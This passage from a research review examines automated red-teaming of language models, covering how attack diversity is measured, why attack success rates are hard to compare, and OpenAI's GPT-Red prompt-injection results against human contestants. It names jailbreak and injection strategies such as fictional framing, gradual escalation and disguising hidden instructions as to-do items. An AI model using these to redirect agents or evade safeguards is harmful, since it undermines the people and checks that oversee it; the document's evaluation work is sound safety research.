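| Strategy only | 0.35 |

Changing the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.07, while changing the request lowered it by 0.37. The pattern held for a second embedding model and a second list of strategies. An attacker that applies one strategy to many requests can therefore look much more varied than one that tries many strategies on the same request.

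Song and colleagues correct for this with a method called LEACE, which alters the embeddings so that no linear classifier can identify which request an attack was for. Across the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, attacks from an earlier system called ADV-LLM had an average distance of 0.305 before the correction, compared with 0.372 for CoFiBreak. After the correction, CoFiBreak's distance was 0.363, but ADV-LLM's was 0.004 because nearly all of its apparent variety had come from the requests.

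LEACE removes only the information about the request that a linear classifier could use, so some may remain. It also doesn't remove padding, so remarks about football would still count as variety because they are unrelated to the request.

### Filling a grid

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces distance with a grid of attack styles and topics. A language model rewrites existing attacks to fit particular cells, and each cell keeps the best attack found for it so far. A strong attack in one cell therefore can't displace a weaker one in another.

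In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, Rainbow Teaming produced 33 distinct successful attacks, far more than the reinforcement-learning attackers did with or without a curiosity bonus. But it can only search combinations of styles and topics that someone has chosen in advance. It also depends on how well a model that hasn't been trained to write attacks follows instructions to write them.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

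A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, changes the goal of training. Instead of finding the attack with the highest reward, the attacker learns to write every attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

p(y) = R(y) / Z

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. An attack with a reward of 0.8 should appear twice as often as one with 0.4, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would abandon the second. Training reduces the squared error

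(log Z + log p(y) − log R(y))²

How varied the attacks are depends on how researchers define R. In the version that Yun and colleagues describe, R(y) is p₀(y) exp(score/b), where p₀ is the starting model. This gives exactly the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a penalty, so the optimum is no more varied. A GFlowNet may get closer to it, partly because it can keep learning from stored attacks.

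Kwon and colleagues aim to make each attack's probability proportional to the judge's score itself. Attacks scoring 0.9 and 0.8 should then appear in a ratio of 1.125 to 1, compared with 148 to 1 in the earlier example with a weak penalty. This makes the attacks much more varied, but it also makes the method more vulnerable to a noisy judge. A string of gibberish that scores 0.2 should appear a quarter as often as an attack that scores 0.8, and there are vastly more strings of gibberish than working attacks.

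Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, makes three changes. The first avoids estimating Z, which is difficult and can destabilise training. It compares attacks in pairs, so Z cancels:

[log(p(y₁)/p(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]²

If two attacks have rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 but the attacker writes the first nine times as often as the second, the error is (log 9 − log 2)², or about 2.3. The error is zero when the attacker writes the first twice as often. The second change ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise. The third gives no reward to an attack if its least likely words are too improbable, which filters out gibberish.

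Kwon and colleagues tested the effect of each change:

| Version | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Original GFlowNet, with a penalty for leaving the starting model | 14 |
| Original GFlowNet, with the gibberish filter instead | 67 |
| Pairwise comparison, with the filter | 108 |
| Pairwise comparison, with the filter, ignoring small differences | 121 |

Without either the penalty or the filter, both the original and the pairwise versions settled on gibberish and found no successful attacks. Replacing the penalty with the filter produced the largest gain, so better protection against the judge's errors increased variety more than the new training objective did.

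Kwon and colleagues got their main result, 134 distinct attacks, by counting groups of attacks with similar embeddings, so the problems with distance apply here too. The count also depends on how many attacks succeed. Stable-GFlowNet's 134 groups came from about 948 successes, while another attacker, Jailbreak-R1, had only about 75 successes, practically all of them distinct. Stable-GFlowNet found more distinct attacks in the same number of attempts, but its individual successes were not necessarily more varied.

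### Changing the target so that old attacks stop working

Yun and colleagues' method, Active Attacks, trains an attacker against a target and then teaches the target to refuse everything the attacker has found. The attacker then restarts from its original weights against the improved target. After several rounds, a final attacker trains on the attacks from every round. The variety of attacks levelled off after about five rounds, and updating the target added only 6% to the training time.

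In Tava's experiments, by contrast, attackers narrowed even though the target kept adapting. Restarting the attacker may explain the difference. Tava's attackers kept their weights, so their tendencies carried over from one update to the next. In Active Attacks, each round's attacker can still narrow, but it starts afresh, and the pool keeps what earlier attackers found.

Yun and colleagues also saw attackers with high embedding distance concentrate on one type of harm, so they introduced a measure called categorical distance. Llama Guard 2 assigns each attack to one of 11 hazard categories, and categorical distance is the share of attack pairs that fall in different categories. It is about 5/6, or 0.83, if attacks are spread evenly over six categories, and zero if they all fall in one.

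Active Attacks covered 6 of the 11 categories. The examples from each of the three other trained attackers fell into a single category, which was computer intrusion for two of them and privacy for the third, the GFlowNet.

Rewording can't raise categorical distance unless it changes the category, but categorical distance doesn't measure variety in strategy. An attacker that used the same fictional framing for six types of harm would also score 0.83.

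The count of six categories may also be too high. The only example for "specialized advice" is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus. For two other targets, the examples are questions about keeping other people off one's own network and about Spanish laws against assault. None of these looks like a harmful request. Llama Guard 2 supplied both the categories and the reward, so one misclassification could give an attacker a reward and a new category.

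### Rewarding neglected strategies

CoFiBreak rewards strategy directly. The attacker writes 28 versions of a conversation for each harmful request, and GPT-4.1 mini labels every turn using a list of seven broad strategies, such as role play and gradual escalation. The main part of the reward for attack i is

−Σ pᵢₖ log p̄ₖ, summed over the strategies k

where pᵢₖ is the share of the attack's labels that belong to strategy k, and p̄ₖ is the average share across the group. Suppose three of four attacks use only role play and the fourth uses only an appeal to authority. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so each role-play attack earns −log 0.75, or 0.29, and the appeal to authority earns −log 0.25, or 1.39.

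A second reward encourages attacks to differ in wording and framing, which it measures by comparing embeddings of the attacks with the request removed. Both rewards apply only when an attack scores above a threshold for effectiveness. When Song and colleagues set that threshold to zero in a small test, the distance between attacks rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but the success rate on the first attempt fell from 67% to 41%.

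The strategy reward can only spread attacks over strategies that already appear in the group. If all 28 attacks use role play, they all get the same reward, so nothing pushes the attacker towards other strategies. A strategy the attacker uses 5% of the time will appear in about three-quarters of groups, but one it uses 1% of the time will appear in only a quarter.

The researchers compared CoFiBreak with SEMA, a similar attacker that trains on success alone. Both trained against Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers then sent the same attacks to other models. These are the shares of requests for which at least one of ten attacks succeeded:

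| Target | SEMA, AdvBench | CoFiBreak, AdvBench | SEMA, HarmBench | CoFiBreak, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 98.8% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.4% | 71.0% | 24.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 26.9% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | 92.5% | 87.4% | 89.9% |

The extra variety made almost no difference against the training target, where SEMA already succeeded on nearly every request. It helped most against Claude Opus 4.6. CoFiBreak trained on 416 of AdvBench's 520 requests, so HarmBench is the better test of requests outside its training data. The advantage on HarmBench was smaller but still large.

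Song and colleagues counted strategies using a separate, much finer list of 397. They compared the attackers after equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new strategy. CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5 mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The targets also had different weaknesses. Fictional framing was the most common successful strategy against GPT-5 mini, while asking for instructions step by step was the most common against Claude and Gemini. An attacker that had converged on fictional framing could therefore make either of those two look safer than it is.

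### Rewarding strategies that are new

CoFiBreak trains with a fixed list of strategies, so it can't reward one that isn't on the list. PIPETTE, which writes prompt injections for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), builds its list as the attacker trains.

When an attack succeeds, a language model writes a short explanation of how the attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. PIPETTE then looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce these explanations. One strategy is to pretend the user's task is already finished, and another is to present the hidden instruction as an item on the agent's to-do list.

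A language model rates each new attack from 1 to 5 for how completely the known strategies explain it. PIPETTE rescales the rating to an explainability score between 0 and 1, and the attacker earns

success × (1 − explainability score)

A successful attack that known strategies fully explain earns no bonus. If the rating is 2, the score is 0.25 and the bonus is 0.75. PIPETTE regularly adds new strategies to the list and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't keep earning the bonus by repeating one discovery or returning to an earlier one.

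He and colleagues used the same score to test whether other attackers keep finding new strategies. They built lists from the successful attacks of RL-Hammer and PISmith, another prompt-injection attacker, and checked how well each list explained an unseen set of attacks that imitate a chat system's formatting. With Qwen3-4B as the target, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after early training. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These scores show that the two older attackers stopped getting closer to this set of attacks, but they could still have been finding other kinds of strategies.

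### Who labels the strategies?

Every measure of variety here depends on a model's classification:

| Method | What counts as variety | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Distance between attacks | An embedding model |
| Kwon and colleagues | Groups of similar attacks | An embedding model and a similarity cut-off |
| Yun and colleagues | Types of harm | Llama Guard 2 |
| Song and colleagues | Strategies from a list of 397 | GPT-4o mini |
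| He and colleagues | How well known strategies explain unseen attacks | A language model |

A count of distinct strategies is especially sensitive to labelling errors, because a strategy needs only one label to count. In CoFiBreak's evaluation, GPT-4o mini checks each turn of a conversation against the 20 most similar entries on the list. Suppose an attacker has 100 successful conversations of five turns each and always uses the same strategy. The labeller then makes 10,000 decisions, and wrongly accepting 1% of them would add about 100 false labels. Spread evenly over the list, these would credit the attacker with more than 80 strategies that it never used. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on a few similar entries, so the inflation would be smaller.

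Song and colleagues require the labeller to quote at least 15 characters from the turn to support each label. This prevents labels with no basis in the text, but the labeller can still attach the wrong label to a real quotation. The same labeller graded both attackers, which makes the ratio more reliable than the raw counts. However, an attacker that varies its characters and settings could trigger a wider range of false labels, which would also inflate the ratio.

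Some entries on the list also describe what an attack asks for rather than how it gets past the target's defences, such as asking where to buy illegal goods or openly requesting help with a crime. An attacker could gain such strategies by asking for different things.

In PIPETTE, labelling errors also affect training. If the grader mistakes a reworded attack for a new strategy, the attacker earns a bonus for rewording, which is the problem the method was supposed to solve. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the grader against human labels. Experts could check any of these methods by labelling a random sample of successful attacks without knowing which attacker wrote them.

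### Testing variety by training a defender

Researchers can also test for diversity without strategy labels. They train a target on the attacks one method found, then attack it with other methods. If the training attacks were varied, the target should also resist attacks it has not seen.

Yun and colleagues' lopsided result comes from this kind of test. The broader attacker's 31.28% is an average of three runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, since against three other targets the broader attacker averaged between 24% and 31% and the narrower one stayed below 1%.

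A target that refuses too much would also do well on this test. If it learned to refuse questions about treating tetanus, it would block more attacks but be less useful. Yun and colleagues found no meaningful loss on six general benchmarks, but these cover skills such as reasoning and arithmetic, so they would not necessarily detect a habit of refusing harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

He and colleagues ran a stricter version. They trained agents on attacks from each of the three methods, using either reinforcement learning or supervised examples, and then tried three unseen attacks on 40 new tasks. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the hidden instruction. These are the numbers of tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked:

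| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith compromised 69% of the training tasks when Qwen3-4B was the target, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer, yet training on its attacks produced a weaker defender in three of the four rows. He and colleagues conclude that a high success rate during red teaming doesn't guarantee a robust defender. The evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse for training comes mostly from the first row, since the results in the other rows differ by only one or two tasks.

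PIPETTE's advantage is more consistent, and it doesn't seem to come from agents refusing to act. In seven of eight comparisons on tasks with no attack, agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks completed more of their work than agents trained on the other attacks.

The test still doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because PIPETTE also collected the most attacks. It collected 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, compared with 7,132 for PISmith and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the result, since PISmith's larger collection gave no clear benefit over RL-Hammer's. Training agents on equal numbers of attacks from PIPETTE with and without the strategy reward would show how much the reward contributes.

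## When can two attack success rates be compared?

A single confirmed jailbreak shows that a target has a weakness, but people use attack success rates to make a bigger claim, which is how targets, attacks or defences rank against each other. The ranking is fair only if the rates were measured with the same definition of success, requests, number of attempts and judge, and with equally capable attackers. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

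Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem with a medical trial. A new treatment isn't shown to be better when a larger share of its patients survive for two years than survive for three years on the old one. The two rates measure different things, and enrolling more patients wouldn't change that. Attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. The definition of success, the requests, the attempts and the attackers determine the quantity, while the judge largely determines the accuracy.

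### What counts as success

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Another 18 left the definition to the judge model, so readers have to infer it from the judge's instructions or training.

Definitions of a successful attack differ mainly over whether the target must produce something that could cause harm or only has to do what the attacker asked. Wan and colleagues used both standards. They labelled a response about weapons or hacking as a success if it gave steps, even if the steps would not work, but they counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. When one target answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged the story for violence and two others treated it as parody.

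An attack success rate also depends on the cut-off, the lowest score that counts as a success. In one study, a judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Two teams using different cut-offs could therefore give the same responses to the same judge and report rates that differ more than threefold.

### Changing the judge can reverse a ranking

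Chouldechova and colleagues point to an earlier jailbreak study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion in which changing the judge changed which model looked weaker. With a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, respectively. If the judges had differed only in strictness, both rates would have moved in the same direction. The rates alone don't show which judge was right.

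Wan and colleagues found a smaller reversal and could explain it, because they had human labels. They attacked Llama 2 and Llama 3 with GCG, using 520 requests for each:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |

HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 real jailbreaks, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation filter wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, 32 of which were refusals, many mentioning bombs or weapons. A paper that used only one of these judges could have called Llama 3 the safer model or the more dangerous one, depending on the judge, even though the human labels showed little difference. Those labels came from one person, so they are not definitive.

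Attack rankings are just as sensitive. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and graded the results in three ways. These are the average success rates for four of the attacks:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
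| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack translates each request into four languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and the answers back into English. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the rubric. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one target, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success.

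The rubric's ranking may not be correct. Nobody checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts against a formal set of human labels, and the same model wrote the persuasive rewrites for PAP, the attack that came first under Qwen3-30B's grading. The three scoring methods also handled multiple responses differently. For example, keyword matching counted a success if any response passed, while the classifier graded one response that a separate model had picked.

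A judge that is equally accurate on two targets can still make one look weaker than it is. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each target succeed, and the judge classifies about 80% of each target's responses correctly, but it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge detected 76% of successful attacks on the first target and counted 16% of failed ones as successes, with corresponding rates of 90% and 30% on the second.

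Large differences in attack success rate are safer to report than small ones. With each of the eight judges in Wan and colleagues' study, GCG had a much lower success rate than an attack that disables refusal inside the model. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the judge.

### Are the requests equally hard, and actually harmful?

A target can get a high attack success rate by answering requests that it should answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests from a comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the target complied, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several asked whether the model *could* help with a campaign, so a target that said yes had not yet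 done anything prohibited. Chu and colleagues had treated an attack success rate of over 80% against GPT-3.5 in this category as evidence of a weakness.

Success rates are also hard to compare across categories of harm, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. If attacks succeed on 60% of requests about fraud and 20% of those about weapons, the target may be worse at handling fraud, or the fraud requests may be milder. If both sets were random samples of what real users ask, the comparison would show how often the target fails in practice on each subject, though not why.

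Developing an attack on the same requests used to test it also inflates its success rate. A fair comparison tests both attacks on requests that neither team used during development.

### More attempts, higher rates

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of mismatched attempts compares GCG with Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings the target uses to choose its words. The published success rates on a version of Llama 2 were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. GCG got one response per request, after 500 steps of optimisation, while Generation Exploitation got 392 (eight at each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 responses.

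To test whether the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the target's word choices are). The rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave many others that had almost no chance before a small chance, which can be enough when the attacker can keep trying.

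An attack should have to beat the unmodified request sent the same number of times. Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts each on Llama 2. The best method had a success rate of 88%, but most were below 60%. Their baseline sent the unmodified request only once and had a success rate of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests 50 times at a high temperature, the rate was 83%, although they used a slightly different judge.

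*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* ran a similar test at an ordinary temperature. With one response to each unmodified request, Llama 2's success rate was zero under all three grading methods. With 100 responses, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. One of the researchers estimated it at about 42% from an informal reading. The extra attempts exposed real failures, but they also gave each grading method more chances to make a mistake.

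The same study reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many attempts they had and how it arranged them:

| Setup | Rewriting | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) | 32% (one response) |
| Revised | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) | 66% (five responses) |

The revised setup limits each attack to five responses per request, but it also cuts the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one. A search that starts badly can no longer try another starting point, so the drop from 64% to 16% isn't due only to fewer responses. Even with the same number of responses, the rewriting attack needs extra model calls to revise each prompt. Each setup ran only once, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

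"Best attempt" can mean the best attempt on each request or the best template across all requests. Suppose an attack has two templates, and each breaks a different 30 of 100 requests. The success rate is 60% if a request counts when either template works, but 30% if the team reports its best template. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, with PAIR and one other attack, the best single configuration missed requests that other configurations broke.

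### Two correct rates for one model

Suppose two teams test the same model with the same 200 requests and the same attacker, and their judge never makes a mistake. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, whatever the request.

Team A makes one attempt at each request. Ten succeed, so it reports an attack success rate of 5%. Team B makes ten independent attempts at each request and counts the request as a success if any of them works. The chance of that is about 40%, as calculated earlier, so Team B succeeds on about 80 requests and reports 40%. Both rates are correct. Team B's 2,000 attempts include about 100 successes, so its rate per attempt is also 5%.

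Team A could not have predicted the 40% from its own result, because that depends on how the successes are spread. Imagine a second model that always resists 160 of the 200 requests but gives way 40% of the time on the other 40. The expected success rates are:

| Attempts per request | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
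| 50 | 92% | 20% |

The first model is safer against an attacker who tries once or twice, but the second is safer against one who keeps trying. Comparing their attack success rates at only one number of attempts would hide this difference.

Team B's records are more useful than Team A's, because they can also show what would have happened with fewer attempts. If c of n attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random k of them would include a success is

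1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For a request that succeeded twice in ten attempts, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Averaging this over all the requests gives the success rate for three attempts. The formula doesn't work for PAIR or TAP, where each attempt depends on earlier ones, but a team can instead count how many requests had succeeded by each round.

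### When the attacker does not attack

A target can look safe because the attacker barely tested it. Many models refuse to write attacks because of their safety training. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA*, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write them. Another version of the paper gives the 85% figure for off-the-shelf models in general, without supporting data.

Other results suggest that the rate at which attacker models refuse varies a lot. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 25% of the time when it played the attacker in their self-play training. A version modified to remove refusals still refused 7% of the time after training, but they saw no refusals from Qwen models.

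An attacker model's refusals can greatly lower the measured success rate. Suppose one team's attacker refuses to write 85% of the attacks requested, and the attacks it does write work 40% of the time. Only 6% of the team's attempts succeed (0.15 × 0.40). A second team whose attacker never refuses would report 40% for the same target. If the first team recorded the refusals, it could divide 6% by 15% and recover the 40%, provided that its attacker didn't refuse the harder requests more often.

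Some refusals by an attacker model are difficult to detect. When Rahman and colleagues tried Llama-3.3-70B as an attacker, it failed in two ways. Sometimes it refused outright and ignored the required format, which stopped the pipeline. At other times it filled in every field correctly but continued the conversation for many turns without attempting a jailbreak. A success rate would count such a conversation as one in which the target resisted an attack.

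Attackers can also drift from their goal. In early 30-turn runs, *ADVERSA*'s specially trained attacker began to copy the target's friendly tone after about 15 turns, and eventually thanked it for its "thoughtful insights". The main experiment therefore limited runs to ten turns and instructed the attacker to stay on task.

Even then, the attacker refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers warn that Gemini's jailbreak rate of 20% therefore can't be directly compared with Claude Opus 4.6's 40%. They write in one passage that Gemini did not receive three of ten possible attacks, but its five conversations reportedly averaged 8.2 rounds, or 41 in total, so the share was about 7%. The small sample is a bigger problem, since the rates come from one jailbreak in five conversations for Gemini and two in five for Claude.

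### How a weak attacker hides a weak target

An attacker that always cooperates may still not be capable enough. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They first trained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove refusals, so that differences in willingness would not distort the results. The attackers then used PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, which escalates over several turns.

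Models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, were better attackers. Success fell sharply once the target outscored the attacker. For each target, the researchers fitted a curve of roughly this form:

log(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = a + b × (attacker's capability − target's capability)

Here a reflects how easily an equally capable attacker can break the target, and b is how much the difference in capability matters. If the right-hand side is −2, the attack success rate is 12%. The target could be robust and the attacker equally capable (a = −2, with no difference in capability), or the target could be fragile and the attacker weaker (a = 0, with the difference contributing −2). We would need to test the target with several attackers to distinguish these cases.

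Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their test scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, so capability isn't the only factor. But the trend is still a reason for caution about low success rates on the strongest models, because the attackers are often open models with their refusals removed, which may be less capable than their targets.

The type of attack matters as well as its strength. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, one at a time, and attacked each in two ways. A genetic search combined and mutated sentences from a fixed list. In the second method, an attacker model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. These are the success rates for two of the safeguards over 300 attempts each:

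| Safeguard | Genetic search | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model that checks prompts and responses | 3% | 19% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

Someone who tested only with the genetic search would choose the guard model and dismiss the system prompt, while someone who used only the attacker model would do the opposite. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard recognised the genetic search's sentences as a jailbreak, while the attacker model rewrote requests to look harmless.

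The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, while the attacker model tried only 24. The attacker model did better against the guard despite this smaller budget, so that result is convincing. But the smaller budget could explain much of the 7% for the system prompt. The system prompt might be far less effective against an attacker model with more attempts.

A search can also miss weaknesses in a target with no safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search directly against Llama 2, it succeeded on about 15% of requests. They then sent the unprotected model prompts that the search had developed against a protected version, and the success rate was 42%. Since the target was the same, the 15% rate had understated its weakness.

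Sending two targets the same prompts doesn't show which is safer if the prompts were developed against one of them. It is fairer to give the attacker the same budget to adapt to each target, and to report results for more than one kind of attack.

### What a report must state

A success rate is usable if another team could repeat the measurement, or work out why its own result differs. For that, a report must state:

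- what counts as success, including whether the response has to be usable, and the cut-off for any score
- which requests it used, how the researchers chose them, and whether anyone developed the attack on the same ones
- whether the rate is per attempt or per request, how many attempts and separate searches each request got, and when the attack stopped
- the target's exact version, system prompt, temperature and any filters around it
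- the judge's version and instructions, whether it also steered the attack, and its error rates for each target and attack, measured against human labels
- the attacker model, any training to remove refusals, and how often it refused or wrote something that wasn't an attack
- how the rate treats empty responses and technical failures
- the success rate of the unmodified requests with the same number of attempts
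- how much the result varies when the researchers repeat the whole test.

An attack success rate measured on few requests is imprecise. If attacks succeed on 20 of 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, before allowing for judge error or variation between runs.

Researchers should also keep the result of every attempt, because Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't correct a published comparison without these records. If Team B kept them, it could report that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded on 80 of 200 requests, that 5% of single attempts succeeded, and that the attacker never refused. Team A could then see that the two results agree.

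## How do automated findings compare with those of human red teams?

In a 2024 study by the data company Scale AI, people easily outperformed six automated attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a prompt-injection test, compared with 13% for people. Automated attackers improved a lot between the two studies, but we can't measure the improvement by comparing the results, because the studies set different tasks and gave people and machines different advantages.

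### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, starting from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model, which they say makes this the largest published safety training run.

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The training system picks a task for an AI agent, such as searching the web or editing code, and one of several defender models to carry it out.
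2. It picks a place for the attack, such as one search result or one file, and a goal, such as getting the defender to upload private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. It may see everything the defender did, the probabilities the defender gave to each token, and feedback from judge models.
4. GPT-Red submits one final attack. Fixed rules and language models check that it changes only what a real attacker could change, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
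5. The defender encounters the final attack partway through its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers used many defenders with different weaknesses. When they trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders, the attacks that beat one defender did not always beat the others, which suggests the attacker was adapting to each defender.

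### The contest behind the 13%

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI built a replica of a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest. Contestants hid instructions in emails, web pages and code that AI agents would read, and tried to make 13 models take harmful actions in 41 scenarios. The target in the replica was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on the scenarios.

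The conditions on each side were:

| | People in the contest | GPT-Red in the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 271,588 by 464 people, across all models | Not stated |
| Time | Two main waves over two weeks | Not stated |
| Access | The conversation so far, the exact action to cause and the agent's response | Test queries to GPT-5.1, number not stated |
| Incentive | A $40,000 prize pool | Earlier training that rewarded success |
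| Grading | A check of the agent's actions and, in most scenarios, of whether its reply hid them | Not described |

The contestants averaged 585 attempts each, but spread them over many models and scenarios. The website also hid the models' names, so nobody could deliberately target GPT-5.1. The contest included GPT-5.1 only in the second wave, and it received fewer attempts than any other model.

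Differences in grading could matter even more. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if a fixed rule confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply had concealed it from the user. Against robust models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, only 24–46% of the attacks that caused the harmful action also passed the concealment test. An attacker graded on the action alone could score two to four times as high as one that also had to conceal it. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-Red's attacks had to pass both tests.

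### What does the 13% measure?

OpenAI's announcement presents the 84% and the 13% as shares of scenarios. The contest data don't fit that description if it means scenarios in which at least one person succeeded.

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues kept a sample of successful attacks, with at most nine per model in each scenario. The sample includes 109 attacks that beat GPT-5.1, so contestants must have beaten it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios (109 / 9 = 12.1), or 32%. Unless OpenAI's replica left out many of the scenarios where they succeeded, the human figure should be much higher than 13%.

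The 13% also doesn't match the contest's success rate per attempt, which was 8.5% for the weakest model and lower for GPT-5.1. More likely, OpenAI replayed individual human attacks against GPT-5.1 and 13% of them worked. OpenAI describes the result as an average attack success rate, and says that the researchers took scenarios containing human attacks, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. When the contest's organisers reran their full sample of 2,679 attacks, the success rate ranged from 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% against Qwen3 VL, so 13% would be an unremarkable result for a replay.

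If this explanation is right, the comparison favoured GPT-Red. GPT-Red could test and revise each attack against GPT-5.1, while people had developed most of theirs against other models, and only 4% of the full sample came from attacks on GPT-5.1. Replaying an attack once also understates what the attacker could do, because attacks sometimes failed on a second run even against the model they had originally worked on.

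OpenAI's other baseline also suggests that access to the target matters. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could first query the target, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries as GPT-5.5. Training clearly made GPT-Red a stronger attacker, but the published results don't show how much of its lead over people came from training and how much from testing its attacks.

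To settle this, OpenAI would have to disclose how many queries GPT-Red made in each scenario, what they cost, which scenarios the replica included, and how it graded both sides. It would also have to say whether GPT-5.1 could reason before acting, since reasoning was switched off in the contest. GPT-Red is for internal use only, so outside researchers can't repeat the test. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it has missed.

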